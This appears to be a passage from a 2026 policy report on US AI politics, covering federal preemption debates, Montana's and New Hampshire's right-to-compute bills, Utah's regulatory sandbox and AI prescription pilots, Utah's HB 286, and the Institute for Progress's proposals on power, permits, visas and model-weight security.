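The Democrats' victory in November weakened Cato's bargaining position, but Cato still saw an opportunity. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expected members to want heavy regulation but concluded that, because any bill must survive a presidential veto, they might settle for a light law that dealt with the main concerns.

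This is plausible if Democrats want a federal statute badly enough. But a veto only prevents new federal law, so it leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place and other states free to copy them. Democrats who are content with state regulation therefore lose little by refusing a weak bill, while supporters of preemption need Congress to act.

After the election, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation emphasized faster AI adoption more than overriding state laws. Daniel Castro complained that the usual debate over how much to regulate leaves out what government should do to spread AI's benefits. His plan for adoption also accepted some new rules, including environmental standards for data centers and a requirement that their operators pay a fair share of electricity costs. Members of Congress could agree on much of this plan without settling the dispute over state laws.

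By early December, Trahan had moved away from the June bargain and had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts also leave stronger state laws in force. Under any of the three, a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still have to comply with a stricter law in California.

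## Right-to-compute laws, sandboxes and the Abundance Institute

While Congress debated overriding state AI laws, free-market groups also promoted two kinds of state law. A right-to-compute law limits how far state and local governments can restrict the ownership and use of computing power. A regulatory sandbox waives or relaxes certain rules for approved companies during a supervised trial. The Abundance Institute supports both.

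### The Abundance Institute and its allies

The institute's leaders had made the same case elsewhere for years. Chris Koopman ran the technology program at Mercatus and later the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. According to the center's *Christopher Koopman*, he is still affiliated with Mercatus, and Governor Spencer Cox put him on a state privacy commission in 2021. Neil Chilson was acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* lists later jobs at the Utah State center and at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, both founded by Charles Koch.

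Besides testifying and promoting model policy, the staff write for the press, make videos, hold events and visit state capitols. Koopman told the University of Utah, the institute's partner, that they speak for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet", which applies Bastiat's point about unseen losses to their own work.

They also want the public to feel better about technology. The university's article lists old scares that now look silly, such as the beliefs that cycling caused appendicitis and that radio softened the brain. A list like this leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. It's a reason to ask for evidence of harm, but it doesn't show whether the warnings about AI are right.

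A think tank with a dozen staff can't introduce a bill, so it needs allies who can reach legislators. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings conservative state legislators together with companies to write model bills, which the legislators then take back to their states. Americans for Prosperity, another group in the Koch network, has activists in many states and organized the January 2026 letter to Congress on preemption. The Alliance for the Future, a much newer advocacy group, signed the letter and explained why in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*.

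### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had secured a law in 2023 to protect Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

The core provision of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts normally reserve this test, called strict scrutiny, for laws that censor speech or treat people differently by race, and most laws that face it fail. An ordinary business regulation only needs a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, so the act moves rules about computing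 from the easiest test to the hardest.

It covers ordinances, permits and conditions imposed by the state, counties and cities. "Computational resources" include hardware, software, networks and even analog tools for storing information, so on a literal reading a filing cabinet counts. The act names four interests that are compelling enough to justify a restriction:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk management policy
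- stopping fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances caused by data center buildings

The list is open, so a government can argue for others.

Montana's right-to-compute act is weaker than it sounds because it is an ordinary statute. If the legislature later passed its own version of SB 53, the newer and more specific law would normally prevail. The act therefore restrains agencies, counties and cities much more than it restrains the legislature. Its wording is also ambiguous. It describes restrictions on computing as infringing citizens' rights to property and free expression, and a judge could take this to cover every restriction or only those that actually do so. Under the second reading, the act would add little, since Montana's constitution already protects both rights.

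The act's only requirement for private operators is that those using AI to control critical infrastructure write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. They must base it on a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This section of the Montana code sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't require operators to send the policy to anyone. It applies only to AI that makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to disable AI that controls critical infrastructure, but legislators removed that requirement.

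Dropping the shutdown requirement was a mistake, even by the standards of permissionless innovation. Thierer accepts some precaution against immediate and irreversible harm, which a failure at a dam or a power grid can cause, and an off switch is a cheap safeguard.

### A county limits data centers

Suppose a Montana county bans new data centers larger than 50 megawatts for two years because residents worry about noise, water and electricity bills, and a company that wants to build one sues.

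The ordinance is a "government action" under the act's definitions. The county could argue that it is regulating land, not computing, but the definition of computational resources includes infrastructure, so the company would probably win that point. The county would then need a compelling interest.

The county's best argument is noise. A nuisance in common law is a substantial and unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, and a loud hum all night can qualify. Draining a neighbor's well might also qualify. Higher electricity bills would not, so the county would have to persuade the court to expand the definition to include them.

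Even if the court accepted noise as a compelling interest, the ban would probably fail the second half of the test, because the county could solve the problem without keeping data centers out. It could either limit noise at the property line or require quieter cooling equipment. A night-time noise limit would probably survive the test.

This result is sensible for noise, but it works less well when the harm comes from many data centers together, as when each adds a little strain to the grid and none is a nuisance by itself. Some supporters have local bans in mind. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) gives data center moratoriums as its example of heavy-handed legislation that the right would make legislators weigh more carefully.

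### Copies of the Montana law

ALEC made its model Right to Compute Act one of its "Essential Policy Solutions for 2026", according to ALEC testimony in New Hampshire. The state's bill, HB 1124, closely followed the model. ALEC Action said in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill would shift the burden of proof from citizens to government, which would put Thierer's answer to the "permission question" into law. NetChoice also backed the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026).

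New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill, HB 1124, passed a House committee 15 to 0 and the full House by voice vote on March 11, 2026. Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported that the House also killed proposed safeguards for data centers and AI that week. But the Senate sent the bill to "interim study" on May 14, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists it as not having become law.

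The sponsor, Republican Keith Ammon, had also proposed a constitutional amendment under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it in January, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. Unlike Montana's act, an amendment would have bound future legislatures.

The model right-to-compute bill has made slow progress despite its national backing. ALEC Action said New Hampshire would have been the second state, after Montana, to recognize the right to compute.

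### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah set up its sandbox in 2024 through SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* contrasts Utah's use of experiments and targeted consumer protection with broad duties for every company that uses AI.

A company that thinks a state rule is blocking its product goes through roughly these steps, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*:

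1. After an informal conversation, the company sends a proposal of two to ten pages that explains the product and the relief it wants.
2. If the office is interested, the company writes a full plan, typically 20 to 50 pages long. Officials review it first, then outside experts.
3. The company supplies a demonstration version, which officials try to break, along with its privacy policy and proof of insurance.
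4. The two sides negotiate an agreement that sets out the relief, the safeguards and the limits on use. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and the office publishes the agreement.
5. The company launches the product and reports every month, every quarter and at the end of the year.

The relief can be an exemption, a cap on penalties, time to fix a violation before penalties apply, or a promise not to enforce a rule while the company follows the agreed terms. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised the limit on one-year extensions from one to two, so a trial can now last up to three years. The same law lets the office clarify how an existing rule applies to AI without waiving it. The office must audit participants and can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

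Patients in Utah's clinical AI pilots keep their right to sue. The state's AI office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that participating companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money, and that a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. This kind of sandbox relaxes up-front regulation but leaves after-the-fact enforcement in place, as the free-market groups recommend.

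But a sandbox is also a permission system. A start-up has to write a long proposal, satisfy two sets of officials and accept monthly reporting, while a competitor without an agreement still faces the original rule. By Thierer's own reasoning, this favors companies that are good at dealing with regulators. A sandbox is easier to defend if the state uses what it learns to change the rule for everyone.

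### What Utah has learned

By the fall of 2026, Utah had named at least seven companies with agreements. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* identifies the first two, ElizaChat and Dentacor, and the office's FAQ lists the others.

| Company | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Offers emotional support to students in participating school districts |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions |
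| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric prescriptions, such as antidepressants |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and guides physical therapy exercises |

All seven are in health care, although the sandbox is open to any industry. Demand is growing, with about 40 new proposals awaiting evaluation, according to State of Utah slides titled *Healthcare AI*.

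Doctronic's pilot, announced in January 2026, has produced the most evidence. In its first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician checks it afterwards, and in the third, physicians review only a random sample. The AI cannot start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The slides report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Most of the AI's errors were overly cautious, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. These results are encouraging, but the slides give no percentages, and the office had only just begun an independent evaluation. Physicians were still approving every renewal in April, so the results could not show what happens when no one checks a renewal before it is issued.

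The office also found a flaw in its own plan. Doctronic could originally have moved to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. Spread over nearly 200 drugs, that is little more than one renewal per drug. The office now requires 250 for each group of drugs. This is much better, though still a small sample. If none of the 250 renewals contained a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

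1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. One was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the board asked the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot. Some members had worried at a March meeting that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

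The state refused the next day. In its reply to the board (2026), it pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The first point was a good reason not to stop the pilot at that stage, but the second is less convincing because the later changes to the drug list and the 250 rule suggest that the review before launch missed things. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

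The dispute improved the program. The board now has a working group that sees new proposals, and the office plans to have outside evaluators vet them too. Two physicians must at first approve each prescription from Nolla Health, which can start new treatments. They can switch to checking prescriptions afterwards once their agreement with the AI reaches at least 95%. In October, the state announced more pilots and outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

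Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The sandbox is therefore a good way to learn about low-risk uses, such as those involving acne creams, but it can teach regulators little about frontier models.

### The federal SANDBOX Act

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandboxes too, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act to create a federal one. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal regulations lasting up to ten years.

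The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, argues that the bill would create an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The worry about breadth is reasonable because companies are adding AI to many kinds of products. A program for AI products could therefore reach rules that have little to do with AI, such as those on medical devices, lending or aircraft.

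Cruz's supporters can answer that a waiver applies to one company and leaves the rule in force for everyone else, and that many federal rules, like Utah's, predate AI. But ten years is too long for an experiment. Utah's maximum is three, and its office expects to learn something useful within months. A company could build its whole business around a ten-year waiver, which would then be very hard to end.

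### The fight over Utah's HB 286

Utah embraced sandboxes, but some of its Republicans also wanted rules for frontier developers. In January 2026, state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, plus child protection plans if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Its revenue test and incident-reporting deadlines, as summarized by the Better Utah Institute, nearly matched those in California's SB 53. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a revised text of the bill, would also have protected whistleblowers.

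The bill created no new agency and gave private citizens no new right to sue, which an opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) stressed in defending the bill. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On February 12, the White House sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the state senate majority leader, who had sponsored the law that created the sandbox. The memo's whole argument is one sentence, which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials also told Fiefia that no change would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, as Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

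The memo angered some conservatives because President Trump's December order had promised to leave state child safety laws alone. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the administration's AI advisers of "reneging on their guarantees to red-state lawmakers". Half the bill concerned catastrophic risks, which the order did not exempt. The White House could have asked Fiefia to drop that half, but it had ruled out any amendment.

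Two weeks earlier, the Abundance Institute, R Street, Americans for Prosperity and the Alliance for the Future had all signed the January letter, which made the deregulatory groups' general case but named no particular state laws. Critics of bills like Fiefia's also argued that rigid safety plans would slow innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

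Two AI safety organizations, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, campaigned for HB 286. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 shortly before the bill appeared, then paid for a poll and a mass texting campaign. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. Its policy director said that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported the bill. Actual support may be lower, because polls commissioned by advocates tend to use favorable wording.

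The Examiner presents this as outside influence from the left, and national groups clearly did help organize the campaign. They also promoted similar bills in Nebraska and Tennessee. But ALEC does much the same with right-to-compute bills, and who organized a campaign doesn't determine whether its bill is good.

Utah kept regulating AI in narrower ways. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reported that the legislature passed a law on deepfakes in 2026 and that a bill on companion chatbots cleared the House while HB 286 was stuck. In September, Governor Cox called on Congress to create a national framework for advanced AI that included whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in Fiefia's bill (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026).

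## The Institute for Progress on power, talent and security

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more concerned with whether American companies can build enough computing power, and whether foreign spies can steal the results, than with right-to-compute laws, which protect people who already have computing power. Like the libertarian groups, it thinks permits and lawsuits delay construction too long. But it also wants the federal government to choose sites, lend money, pay for research and require better security.

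IFP's founders, Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, both previously worked at libertarian groups. Watney worked at R Street and Mercatus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*, and ICLE's *Alec Stapp* lists a Mercatus fellowship for Stapp. Both then worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, before they launched IFP in January 2022.

IFP came out of the progress movement, also called progress studies. Tyler Cowen of Mercatus and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed that name in a 2019 essay for *The Atlantic*. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published the opening of IFP's manifesto (*Institute for Progress*, 2022), in which IFP complains that productivity growth has been falling since the 1970s and that conservation groups can veto new solar plants.

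### The case for an active state

*Preparing for Launch*, an August 2025 essay, sets out the Institute for Progress's (IFP) reasoning on AI. Its main idea is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws can improve or weaken security, depending on whether defenders or criminals use it first. Companies have little reason to get the order right, or to develop medicines that nobody can patent, so IFP wants public money to fund both. Its favorite precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months.

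This conflicts with Adam Thierer's first premise, that officials cannot know what a new technology will be used for. IFP's partial answer is to watch where AI is improving fastest and sometimes to wait. For example, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be ruinously expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. Officials would still have to pick projects and would pick some bad ones, but a bad grant only wastes money and, unlike a bad ban, doesn't stop everyone else from trying.

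IFP accepts the libertarian criticism that licensing models above a compute threshold is "brittle, top-down control", but thinks the danger remains. It supports some restrictions in biology, where an attacker could release a virus faster than anyone could deploy a defense, and endorses screening synthetic DNA orders.

### Power and permits

The Institute for Progress (IFP) set out its infrastructure plan in *Compute in America* (2024), a series of three papers. In the second, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta estimated that the largest AI clusters would need about 5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, as much as several large nuclear plants produce. A cluster is a group of computers that work together on one task, such as training a model. GPT-4's cluster reportedly used about 30 megawatts (MW).

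The American grid can't supply that much power to one place quickly. Fist and Datta wrote that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, because every jurisdiction on the route has to approve it and the developer needs the right to cross each private property. One line from Kansas to Indiana needed agreements with 1,700 landowners. New power plants also have to wait to connect, and the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) put the median wait at five years for projects in 2023. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, can wait up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

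Delay is a much bigger problem than the price of power for companies building AI data centers. IFP put the cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity adds about $550 a year per chip, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 5%, whereas a chip that sits idle for a year wastes the full $11,250.

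Fist and Datta probably overstated the national shortage. They compared 130 GW of growth in global AI power demand by 2030 with 30 GW of growth in American generation, and concluded that companies would have to build most new capacity abroad. Goldman Sachs, which they also cite, expected global AI demand to grow by only about 20 GW. So far, companies have still built mostly in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026.

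### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action" before they approve it. NEPA sets no pollution limits, so an agency can approve a harmful project if it has studied the harm properly and the project complies with other laws, such as the Clean Water Act.

The quickest form of review is a categorical exclusion, which takes weeks and covers types of action that normally do little damage. Over 99.5% of federal highway projects used one in fiscal year 2022. Other projects need an environmental assessment or, if the effects may be significant, a full environmental impact statement. Opponents can sue over anything the agency left out, so agencies write longer studies to protect themselves. In *Compute in America*, a May 2025 talk, Datta cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission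 line in the Midwest, which took about a decade to approve.

A company that builds on private land with its own money usually avoids a NEPA review, but using federal land or a federal loan triggers one. IFP's plan offers companies both, so it has to speed up reviews that many of them would otherwise never face.

### Special compute zones

In the third paper, published in early 2025, Fist and Datta asked the government to create "special compute zones" for clusters of at least 5 GW (Institute for Progress). Officials would look for sites where power plants could be built quickly, such as federal land, retiring coal plants, nuclear sites and areas suited to geothermal energy. Companies would get faster permits and help with financing. In return, they would have to protect their models against the best foreign hackers.

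The plan relies heavily on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The president could require manufacturers to fill data center orders for turbines and transformers first. The act also allows federal lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this wording might let agencies shorten or waive NEPA review and perhaps override local zoning.

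Suppose a company had decided in January 2025 to build a 5 GW cluster on federal land with its own gas plant. The table assumes two years for a full impact statement (the deadline Congress set in 2023) and three months for a streamlined review. The other times come from IFP.

| Step | Ordinary process | Special compute zone |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | 2 years | 3 months |
| Gas turbines | Largest maker reportedly sold out beyond 2030 | A federal priority order moves the project up the line |
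| Building the gas plant | 3 years | 3 years |
| Power available | 2031 or later | Spring 2028 |
| Alternative: a new transmission line | 10 years, so 2035 | Not needed at first |

The zone saves about three years, but most of the saving depends on legal powers that the government has not used in this way. Fist and Datta admit that Defense Production Act projects have always gone through NEPA review, and a court might not accept a waiver for a commercial data center. A priority order also takes a turbine from another customer, perhaps a utility that needs it to prevent blackouts, without adding to the total supply.

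Gas was meant to supply power temporarily, until cleaner sources could take over. Fist and Datta calculate that three geothermal wells could together generate 10 MW, so a 5 GW cluster would need 1,500 wells. Oil and gas crews drilled far more than that in each major shale region over five years. But the pilot plant Fist and Datta cite produced 3.5 MW, less than a thousandth of what the cluster would need.

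The institute's advice to generate power on site has had mixed results. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that the first data center to pass 1 GW, in March 2026, did so on grid power. The developer Crusoe puts its costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips or a power plant.

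### Visas for AI researchers

Clusters also need people to design and run them, and a large share of the best people come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, examined researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favors more immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies, or 65%.

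Neither figure measures what would happen if the government admitted fewer people. Some of the researchers would have come by another route, and Americans might have founded some of the companies. The country where someone earned their first degree is also only a rough guide to their nationality. Still, the numbers are so large that American AI would probably be weaker without immigration.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) looks for immigration changes that don't need Congress. It suggests, for example, that clarifying the rules for underused visas may be easier to achieve than comprehensive reform. One candidate is the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap. IFP has also asked the Labor Department to add technical jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations for which employers can sponsor a worker for a green card without first advertising for Americans.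 The Biden administration invited comments on the idea but never added the jobs.

IFP's best-known proposal is to give H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, to the applicants with the highest pay. The government has long awarded them by lottery. In December 2025, the Trump administration adopted a rule that improves the odds for better-paid workers, but it compares each salary with others in the same occupation and area. A junior AI researcher in San Francisco can therefore rank below someone in another field who earns less. IFP objected to this, and was right to if the aim is to attract the most valuable people.

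Restrictionists argue that employers use the H-1B to avoid paying Americans more. Ranking applicants by pay addresses much of that complaint because it excludes the lowest-paid workers first. President Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions in September 2025. Universities and start-ups often can't afford that fee, though OpenAI can for a star researcher.

The security objection is harder for IFP to answer because IFP takes espionage so seriously. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals" and that Beijing can put pressure on them through their families and finances. Excluding them all would deprive American labs of many of their best people and might send those people to Chinese competitors. IFP recommends screening people who handle the most sensitive files, which would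 do the labs much less harm.

### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying for the training. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, grades defenses on five levels. Security Level 1 stops an amateur with $1,000, and Security Level 5 (SL5) might stop a top government agency spending $1 billion on one operation. Fist and Datta thought Level 4 was an ambitious but achievable goal for the next clusters.

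Companies have some reason to guard their model weights, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks they will do too little. If China stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind rivals that didn't. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the subject, wrote in a 2025 essay for IFP that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

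Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. The government would study whether a data center that secure is feasible, then build small pilots that run models but don't train them. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would run them, as with the national laboratories. American agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses.

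Nevo wants the tools ready before anyone decides whether to require them. This would burden developers less than a mandate, though taxpayers would pay a lot for protection they might not use. The plan would also leave a gap, because a secure building can't stop an engineer from remembering a training method. RAND has since pointed out that the ideas behind a model are much harder to contain than its weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

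### The Launch Sequence

Nevo's essay is part of the Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects for science and security. Other projects in the collection would monitor wastewater and similar samples for new pathogens, or test whether someone has hidden malicious behavior in a model.

In the most concrete proposal, *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry want the government to spend $100 million on using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust by 2030. Rust is a programming language that prevents common errors in how software handles memory, which cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in the code the project would replace. The project would cost a dollar a line, which is very cheap if the AI doesn't introduce new bugs that people then have to find. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage would instead use AI to find and fix flaws in existing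 code, and would fund tools for the people who defend power grids and other infrastructure.

Private groups have started on some of this. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes security engineers using AI to find flaws and then fixing them alongside the volunteers who maintain the software. The effort covered 19 projects in its first week. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, wants AI companies to help pay for a "Great Refactor Fund", according to ReversingLabs. If they do, the case for federal money weakens, though volunteers can't count on companies to keep paying.

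### What the government has adopted

The government has taken up much more of IFP's plan for construction than of its plan for security. In January 2025, President Biden opened federal sites to AI data centers but required matching new clean power and some security measures. Fist and Datta wanted to drop the clean-power rule and strengthen the security requirements. In July 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, told agencies to find categorical exclusions for data centers, and offered federal land and financial support. A project could qualify simply by costing $500 million or needing more than 100 MW. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

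This undermined IFP's bargain, because companies that can get faster permits anyway have no reason to accept expensive security rules in exchange. The companies had also lobbied for faster permits. Anthropic, for example, asked for new NEPA exclusions for power plants.

NEPA also became weaker in 2025, when the White House rescinded its government-wide regulations and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' reviews. Both changes reduce delays for projects of every kind, including those outside special zones.

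The administration's AI Action Plan promised standards for high-security data centers, but a nonprofit project published the first version of a Security Level 5 (SL5) standard in May 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people have taken part, including decision-makers at AI labs.

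Science funding has moved toward policies that the Institute for Progress (IFP) favors. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research, began with 26 challenges, and the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *Dear Colleague Letter* invites scientists to propose related work. In December 2025 NSF also announced large grants for independent research teams, much like the "X-Labs" that IFP had proposed.

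### Local costs and faster risk

People who live near data centers worry about their electricity bills. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, finds no evidence that data centers are yet a major cause of higher household rates, but wants protections in place before demand grows. Developers could probably afford such protections easily. By IFP's figures, electricity costs only about 5% as much as a data center's hardware, so charging developers for every new line and power plant they need would probably have little effect on their plans.

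Pollution is a more serious problem for the plan. A 5 GW gas plant running all year would generate about 44 million megawatt-hours. At roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, typical of an efficient plant, it would emit more than 17 million tons a year. The plant would probably outlast several generations of chips, so the "bridge" could last for decades.

Some of Fist and Datta's legal ideas would also make local opposition worse. They suggest classifying environmental reviews so that opponents would struggle to sue, and using a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. These measures might be reasonable for a weapons laboratory but are hard to justify for a building that mostly runs a commercial chatbot. People already distrust developers' promises. Heatmap, an energy news site, counted about 100 new disputes over data centers in a single quarter,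 and reported that Elon Musk's xAI had stopped work on a water recycling plant it had promised Memphis.

People who fear catastrophic risks from AI object instead that faster construction leaves less time to learn how to control the models. IFP answers that other countries will build the clusters if America doesn't, and that American officials can better oversee and protect the ones at home. This is a good answer if a cluster would otherwise have been built in Abu Dhabi. But if the company would have built it in Texas two years later, a special compute zone mostly makes the danger arrive sooner. The Carnegie figures suggest that this second case is more common. IFP could have asked companies to test their models for dangerous abilities in return for faster permits, but the conditions it listed were almost entirely about preventing theft.

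## Competition with China and the dispute over chip exports

The other think tanks, like the Institute for Progress, cite foreign competition, especially from China, and most treat it as a reason to regulate AI lightly. They agree much less about whether American companies should sell AI chips to China.

### ITIF, AEI and the two parties

ITIF can talk to both parties because its program has something for each. It wants lighter rules than many Democrats do and more public spending than many Republicans do, and it presents both policies as ways to stay competitive. In a November article for the Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro credits two Democratic governors, Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, with resisting blanket opposition to data centers. He also notes Republican interest in electricity costs and environmental effects.

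Castro wants Congress to push AI into health care, education and transportation, and to consider a national strategy to coordinate investment in robots. He thinks the centrist think tank Third Way puts too much weight on retraining and the safety net. He would do more to help businesses redesign jobs so that workers can move into more productive ones. Research at the Foundation for American Innovation gives the robotics idea some support. Amelia Michael and Emerson Alden found that Japan and Europe are competitive in making industrial robots but the US is not, and that most components are available outside China.

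Businesses already have a reason to adopt tools that save them money, so ITIF has to explain what a government strategy would add. Its case is strongest in health care and education, where governments pay many of the bills and official rules limit what hospitals and schools can buy.

AEI reaches legislators in a different way, because it takes no institutional positions and a legislator from either party can often find a scholar there who agrees. Will Rinehart, for example, supported the moratorium on state laws, and AEI's report on the "lithography loophole" treats the chipmaking machines in Chinese factories as a security problem. In a 2025 op-ed listed by the Foundation for American Innovation, AEI non-resident senior fellow Shane Tews and FAI's Luke Hogg argued that America has to set global technology standards to stay competitive. Export limits are compatible with that goal but in some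 tension with it, since a standard spreads when foreign customers use products built to it.

### Would regulation cost the US its lead?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that overregulation could erase the United States' lead of six to nine months over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). That would happen only if the rules slowed American developers by a large part of those months, which only some proposals would do.

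Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival. Having to publish a safety framework takes staff time but doesn't interrupt training. A 30-day review before each release delays every model by a month, but the company can work on the next model in the meantime, so its public lead falls to five months and stays there. A standing limit on capability growth, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, would set the company back far more. If it halved the company's pace while the rival kept its own, the lead would be gone in a year.

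The race argument is therefore persuasive against long pauses and limits on growth but weak against disclosure requirements. Licensing is somewhere in between, because an understaffed regulator could stretch a 30-day review to 200 days. China also regulates its developers, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment.

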